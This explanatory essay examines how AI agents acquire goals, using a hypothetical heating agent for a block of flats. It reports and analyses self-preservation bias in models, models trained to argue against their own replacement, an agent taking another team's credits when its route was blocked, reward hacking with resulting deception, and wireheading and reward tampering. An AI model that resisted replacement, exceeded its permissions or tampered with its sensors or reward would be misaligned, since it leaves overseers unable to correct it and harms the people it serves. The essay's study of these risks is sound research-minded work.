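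Some models do respond to their own prospects, but so would a character based on people or on fictional robots that fear deletion. A role-reversal test suggests that the models are playing such a character. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), each model judged the same proposed upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. Many models favoured whichever system they were told they were, though as the system in use they showed less bias when the replacement's advantage was larger. Each model had the same weights in both roles, so the change in which system it favoured came from the prompt.

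### When narrow training changes wider aims

The early experiments on learned aims used small game-playing agents. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it had to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

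The CoinRun agent learned to head for a wall instead of a coin. Later work found that narrow training can change a language model's behavior far more broadly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. When asked about unrelated topics, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave people. The effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

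Researchers at Anthropic found a similar pattern with rewards later that year. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests during training also became more deceptive in other settings. When it was trained with instructions that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the increase in deception disappeared.

These controls separate two of the explanations. Both versions of Betley's experiment used the same flawed code, and both versions of Anthropic's rewarded cheating. If the trained behaviour or the reward alone fixed a model's wider aims, those aims should have been alike in both versions of each experiment. They weren't, and the versions differed in what the behaviour implied about whoever was doing it. The models seem to have learned something about what sort of character they were, and applied it in situations unrelated to code.

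Training can supply a survival-like aim in the same way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single-turn answers that favour their own continued operation. For example, when asked whether it is alive, the model replies that it isn't biologically, but that replacing it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another version of the answers recommended keeping the model for practical reasons, without giving it a personal stake. In 36 test conversations of up to eight turns, the models trained on answers with a personal stake showed the strongest self-preserving behaviour.

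The models learned to argue for their own survival from examples of text, much as a model learns which word is likely to follow another. They never had to stay alive to learn this. The disposition came from reducing prediction error during training, although the models did not argue for predicting well.

### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

Some AI safety researchers argue that a system can't be good at long tasks without behaving as if it wanted something. Nobody can write a complete plan for a year of biology experiments, because each result changes what to do next. To succeed, a system must keep finding new ways to reach the same goal when obstacles arise. These researchers use "wanting" to mean only this persistence, whether or not the system has feelings. The goal may not be the one its trainers intended.

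Critics reply that a system can do all this by choosing, at each step, the action that would best lead to X. If the user replaces X with Y, the system will pursue Y just as well. The goal then comes from the instruction, which people can change, whereas arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on the AI having a goal that people can't easily change. A chess program can also plan many moves ahead without reacting when someone tips over the board.

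Defenders of the argument can answer that the model is only one part of the agent. The model together with its instruction, tools and loop does keep returning to X, and people may not be watching closely enough to replace X in time. This is a fair point about the whole system, but it means that people assembled the want, at least at the start.

The office tasks offer some evidence that an agent can be good at a task without getting round every obstacle to it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that models completed nearly 99 per cent of the tasks when the permitted route was open. Faced with the same blocked route and a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcut in any of their 168 attempts each. But these tasks were short, and an agent that stopped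 at every obstacle would rarely finish a project lasting months. Developers who reward agents for finishing will tend to make them more persistent.

A long project also gives an agent time to reconsider what its goal means. Some researchers expect capable agents to do this and conclude that they had misunderstood their goals. Others answer that a person can think about why she gets thirsty and still be thirsty, and that developers have trained models very heavily to follow instructions. On the island, the juggling agent changed its mind about what counted as a catch but kept juggling.

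## What each account implies for designing artificial agents

Suppose an engineer is building an agent to run the heating in a block of forty flats and keep the building stocked with fuel, filters and light bulbs. The agent can read thermometers, open valves, order goods and write to the tenants. The engineer could base its goals on mismatches, on its own upkeep, or on instructions and reward, and each choice would produce a different agent.

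### One heating agent, three designs

The mismatch agent has a model that predicts the temperature of every flat and the level of every stock, and a list of the values it prefers. If it predicts 20 degrees in flat 12 but measures 15, it looks for a cause. When it finds a stuck valve, it adopts the goal of freeing it, even though nobody told it about the valve.

The upkeep agent regulates its own variables, such as its battery charge, the wear on its pumps, and the balance of the account that pays for its repairs. Tenants pay into this account only when their flats are warm, so the agent learns to heat flats much as a simulated animal learns to walk to its food. It acquires a new objective whenever it discovers another way to restore one of its variables. If tenants would also pay for clean stairs, it may start hiring cleaners.

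The instructed agent is a language model that developers trained with rewards for managing buildings. Each morning the manager tells it what he wants, such as 20 degrees in every flat and 100 filters in the store. He can give it a new objective in one sentence.

| Design | When it stops | How a person corrects it | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | Its readings match what it predicts and prefers | Edit its preferences, or the rules that turn a surprise into a goal | If it learns preferences from experience, a winter with a broken boiler teaches it to prefer 14 degrees |
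| Upkeep | All its variables are within range | Move a set point, or change what its income depends on | It neglects tenants who can't pay, and resists replacement |
| Instructions and reward | It has carried out the instruction, if the instruction has an end | Give a new instruction, or retrain it | It pursues something that merely went along with reward in training |

The last failure can develop gradually. If the agent were rewarded for reducing tenants' complaints, it would at first get more reward by repairing radiators. Once the radiators worked, the easiest way to reduce complaints further might be to make the complaint form longer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a model trained in several stages ends up with a goal that differs from its developer's intent in ways nobody can fully describe, and that stronger optimisation widens the difference. It recommends limiting optimisation,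 but also holds that nobody can tell in advance when optimisation will become dangerous, which makes it hard to know where to set the limit.

### Are agents with set points safer?

An agent that earns a point for every filter in the store always prefers 101 filters to 100, so it may keep adding them until they fill the stairwells. If its reward is instead −(n − 100)², where n is the number of filters, it does best at exactly 100, and 200 filters are as bad as none. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips because more are always better. Kiefer remarks that a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening.

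Squared penalties also help an agent balance several objectives. Suppose two flats are each six degrees too cold, and there is enough fuel for six degrees of heating in total. An agent that counts only the total degrees gained has no reason to divide the fuel. With squared penalties, heating one flat fully leaves a penalty of 0² + 6² = 36, while sharing the fuel leaves 3² + 3² = 18, so the agent shares. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) built test environments around this kind of balance because he thought AI safety research had neglected it.

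*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep such a balance. In one task, a level with a target of 100 drifted at random, and at each of 100 steps the model chose how much to add. The model earned one point per unit added, but whenever the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly kept the level near its target.

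When language models had to regulate two independent levels, they often managed both for a while and then let one rise without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished with a level 10,978 above its target. Near the end, it added 325 units in a single step, which earned 325 points but brought a penalty of more than 100,000. The model was given the penalties at every step.

In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two totals. Rewards shrank as each total grew, and imbalance was penalised. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total from the eleventh step onwards. By the last step this gained it about 0.9 points and lost it 460. Telling the models that they needed to balance the totals helped, but did not stop the failures.

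Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a habit of maximising left over from training and a tendency to copy recent actions. Copying fits the most extreme run well, because at one stage the model's additions went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, as if it were continuing a number series. These models had a target only in their instructions, and the tests show that stating a target doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to it. The tests aren't evidence against controllers with a built-in set point, such as thermostats, which have no recent actions to copy.

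Stronger models might do better on these simple tasks, but long tasks still cause trouble. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes tests of language-model agents in simulated economies. Every model broke some safety constraints, and models that followed the rules at first did not always keep following them under sustained pressure. An instruction can also make an agent stop balancing its goals. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) warns that a model which normally protects living things may destroy them when it has a quota to meet or is told to treat one measure as its sole objective. Similarly, an agent whose manager writes "only the fuel bill matters this month" might disregard the tenants.

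Some limits also shouldn't be balanced against other objectives. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that optimising systems treat values that should be firm constraints as weights they can trade against others. Suppose the two flats are still three degrees too cold, and running the boiler harder would warm each by a degree but push carbon monoxide one unit over its limit. The penalty for cold would fall from 18 to 8 and the penalty for carbon monoxide would rise from 0 to 1, so the agent runs the boiler harder. The engineer can prevent this by making the agent reject any plan it predicts will break the limit, before it adds up the penalties. This objection is to how she combines the objectives, so she can still use set points for the temperatures.

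An agent that can't reach its set point may also be less cautious than one that can. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less than they need, and reliable ones when they expect to get enough. The paper uses a simple rule that behaves in a related way, in which the agent scores each option by multiplying the option's share of past choices by how far its results are above or below the target.

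Suppose the heating agent has bought 80 per cent of its fuel orders from a supplier that delivers 70 sacks on average, and 20 per cent from one that delivers 60. If it needs 50 sacks, the scores are 0.8 × 20 = 16 and 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it stays with the better supplier. If it needs 100, the scores are 0.8 × (−30) = −24 and 0.2 × (−40) = −8, so it switches to the worse one. Switching is sensible when there may be a good supplier the agent hasn't found yet. But if no supplier can deliver 100 sacks, the agent will never stop switching. An engineer who relies on a set point to keep an agent stable has to check that the agent can reach it, even when cold weather raises the need for fuel.

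### An exact target and endless checking

An agent may not stop even if its goal is reachable. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by doing nothing.

The manager's 100 filters raise the same problem. Suppose one count makes the agent 99 per cent sure that there are exactly 100, and each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. Its confidence rises to 99.9 per cent, then 99.99, and the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. If the agent has no other goal and loses nothing by counting, it will keep counting, and it may buy cameras and computers to help.

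This argument applies to an agent that tries to maximize its probability of success. A thermostat stops when the reading is right because it has no measure of how reliable the reading is. An agent can also stop counting because a recount takes time or effort it could use for something else, which is why most people stop. If a recount must add more than 0.1 percentage points of confidence to be worthwhile, the agent will make the first recount, which adds 0.9 points, and skip the second, which adds 0.09.

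Critics answer that the agent could write a second program to do the counting and leave out the penalty. If the penalty was for the agent's own effort, using a tireless helper would avoid almost all of it. Defenders of balanced objectives reply that the agent is responsible for what its helper does, and that the helper's use of money, space and electricity would damage the agent's other objectives. This reply works for any damage those objectives cover. It gives the engineer a reason to penalize the agent for all the electricity the building uses, whichever program uses it, rather than for the agent's own effort.

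A deadline also helps, because nothing the agent does after it can change whether it succeeded. If the goal is to have 100 filters in the store at noon on Friday, the agent has no reason to keep working on it that afternoon. A goal of delivering them "as soon as possible" is riskier, because an agent that has already delivered the filters can still act on the small chance that it hasn't. Extreme measures are less attractive when the goal repeats every week, because an agent that took over the building to recount this week's filters might provoke the manager into switching it off before next week's delivery.

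### Tampering with sensors and standards

An agent that trusts its readings can stop once they match its goal, even if they are false. If a flat is at 17 degrees and the setting is 20, the agent can close the gap by heating the flat, moving the thermometer next to a radiator, or lowering the setting. Kiefer calls it "wireheading" when an agent changes its own sensors to get more reward, and "reward tampering" when it changes the reward function itself.

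Which of these appeals to an agent depends on how it scores its plans:

| Plan | Gap between later reading and later setting | Gap between predicted temperature and present setting |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the flat | 0 | 0 |
| Move the thermometer | 0 | 3 |
| Lower the setting to 17 | 0 | 3 |

An agent that compares later readings with later settings has no reason to prefer heating the flat to tampering with the readings or settings, and it will probably tamper because heating uses fuel. An agent that predicts the flat's actual temperature and compares it with the present setting will find that tampering would leave the tenants cold. Kiefer makes the related point that an agent must use its current reward function to decide whether to change it.

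This protects an agent that plans with a good model of the building. It does much less for one that learns by trial and error, because if it happens to move the thermometer and its reward goes up, training will make it more likely to move it again. With that kind of agent, she has to keep the thermometers out of its reach or measure its success with thermometers it doesn't control.

Kiefer also imagines a powerful text predictor that takes over resources so that it receives only inputs it can easily predict. This risk is more realistic for an agent that chooses its actions to avoid prediction errors than for a model trained on existing text. For example, tenants make a building's temperature harder to predict when they open windows and give parties. Such an agent could predict the temperature better if it locked the windows, and better still if the tenants moved out.

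The upkeep agent has some natural protection against falsifying its battery reading, because doing so would make it lose power. An agent that falsifies flat 12's temperature loses nothing. But as Kiefer notes, the prospect of being destroyed affects an agent's choices only if the agent treats its destruction as very bad. The protection also doesn't extend to the tenants.

Some designers put the standard in a separate program. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that surrounds a language model and regulates it as a thermostat regulates a room, to keep its answers calm and responsive to evidence when a user is hostile. The control rule is fixed, so the same measurements always produce the same correction. But the measurements are another model's ratings of the conversation, which can vary. In the block of flats, a fixed rule could turn on the boiler whenever a language model inferred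 from tenants' messages that they were cold. Even if the engineer had verified the rule completely, the building could stay cold because the model misread a polite message as a contented one.

### Agents that look for surprises

An agent that seeks good surprises has little incentive to keep doing a job it already does well. Gershman says that a goal is "played out" once the agent has reached it, and counts this as an advantage over agents that maximise value, which would stay at the end of a maze and collect the reward repeatedly. This is a drawback for a heating agent, because the tenants want 20 degrees every day, but after a year of success the agent expects no further surprise from providing it.

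Gershman's examples of human goals suggest what such an agent might do next. One man holds a record for cleaning three office windows in 9.14 seconds, and another for visiting 46,495 pubs. Nothing outside these activities requires people to choose such goals, but once they have chosen them, they pursue them efficiently. The heating agent might try to warm the whole building in record time, or with the fewest valve movements. It would gain nothing by letting flats cool just to warm them again in the usual way, because it could already predict the result.

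Such an agent may also avoid bad news. Gershman notes that an agent expecting a negative prediction error should put it off for as long as possible, and he connects this with people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. Suppose the heating agent suspects that its boiler is worse than it has estimated, and that testing it would produce an error of −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, waiting ten days shrinks the error's present value to −0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about −0.17. The agent therefore has a reason to delay the test, whereas a building manager would want a suspect boiler tested first.

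These agents do keep finding goals, but how dangerous this is depends on the goals available to them. An engineer could let the agent choose what to practise in a simulated building, where a record attempt harms nobody, and give it fixed temperature targets in the real one. She could also give more weight to value, so that the agent keeps doing what it has mastered.

### Machines with interests of their own

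Some researchers blame the faults of current models on the way developers build them, and want machines that maintain themselves instead. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) argues that models trained on human approval tend to agree with users when they should inform them, and that a model's parameters no longer change once it is trained. It proposes replacing top-down optimisation with "autopoietic" systems, which continually produce and maintain themselves.

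Being a snapshot does help the people responsible for a model, however, because they can test it before release and expect the released copy to have the same weights. If a system keeps rebuilding itself, the results of last month's test may no longer apply.

The upkeep agent's interests can also conflict with the tenants'. During a power cut, a small generator might run either the agent's computer or the pumps that heat the flats, but not both. If the agent considers only its own variables, it will power the computer unless it expects cold tenants to harm it more later. The engineer could add the tenants' temperatures to the variables it regulates, as in the simulated agents that helped each other only after designers had linked their needs. But then the agent cares about the tenants because the engineer added their temperatures, and she could have done the same for a machine with no needs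 of its own.

Kiefer accepts that genuinely motivated machines might be self-interested, but thinks we can at least address this problem. Trying to give a system good values makes sense only if it can value something, and people already pass on values through upbringing and culture. He thinks trusting machines that merely appear to be coherent agents is the greater immediate danger. In his view, living agents are not committed to preserving themselves above all else, and machines whose thinking depends on their particular hardware could not copy their knowledge as easily as digital programs do, which would limit how far they could scale.

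Children are born with needs for company and approval that make them responsive to their parents. A machine that needs only charge and spare parts would lack these, so the comparison with upbringing offers limited reassurance. One proposal is therefore to start artificial agents with several simple needs, including a need for human approval, and let more complex goals develop as the agents try to satisfy them all. Competition among the needs should stop any one from taking over. But these needs never stay satisfied for long, so the agent would lose the main safety advantage of a set point, which is that an agent can stop acting once it reaches it. Its goals would also be hard to predict because they would depend on its history.

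Kiefer urges great caution about creating complex synthetic life and says people should do it only with extremely good reason. Heating flats is probably not a good enough reason. Nobody asks whether it is fair to replace a boiler with a cheaper model, but the manager would have to ask this about the upkeep agent if it really cared about its own continuation.

### What a developer should inspect

For a mismatch agent, a developer should inspect predictions and preferences separately, because a cold flat can be expected, unwanted, both or neither. For example, she can simulate a winter in which a heating agent's boiler stays broken. The agent should come to predict 14 degrees and still prefer 20. If its preference also falls, it is learning its preferences from its failures to heat the flat. She should also read the rules that turn explanations into goals, since they determine whether the agent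 attributes a cold flat to the valve or to the tenant who opened a window.

For an upkeep agent, she should first examine the list of regulated variables, the range for each, and the penalty for leaving it. She can then create conflicts between the agent's variables and the tenants' comfort, such as the power cut, and see which it protects. Testing the agent while the building is warm and the account is full would reveal little, because every variable is in range. She should also tell the agent that a replacement is coming and see what it does.

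If an agent runs on instructions and reward, the developer has to search longer for the source of its goals, examining the manager's instructions, the written principles behind them, and the signals that trained the model. If complaints affected the agent's reward, she can compare the number of complaints with readings from thermometers that the agent can't alter. If complaints fall while flats stay cold, the agent has learned the wrong goal from its reward, and changing this morning's instruction may not remove that goal. The test also has to be long enough for problems to appear. In one of Pihlakas and Kuriakose's runs, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about forty steps before one began to climb, so a twenty-step test would have missed the problem.

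In practice, a building agent would probably combine these designs. It might take the manager's instructions through a language model, control the radiators with feedback loops, and protect its own battery. If flat 12 is cold, the cause could be a misread message, a drifting temperature preference, or the agent saving its own battery. The developer would need records of all three to tell which.
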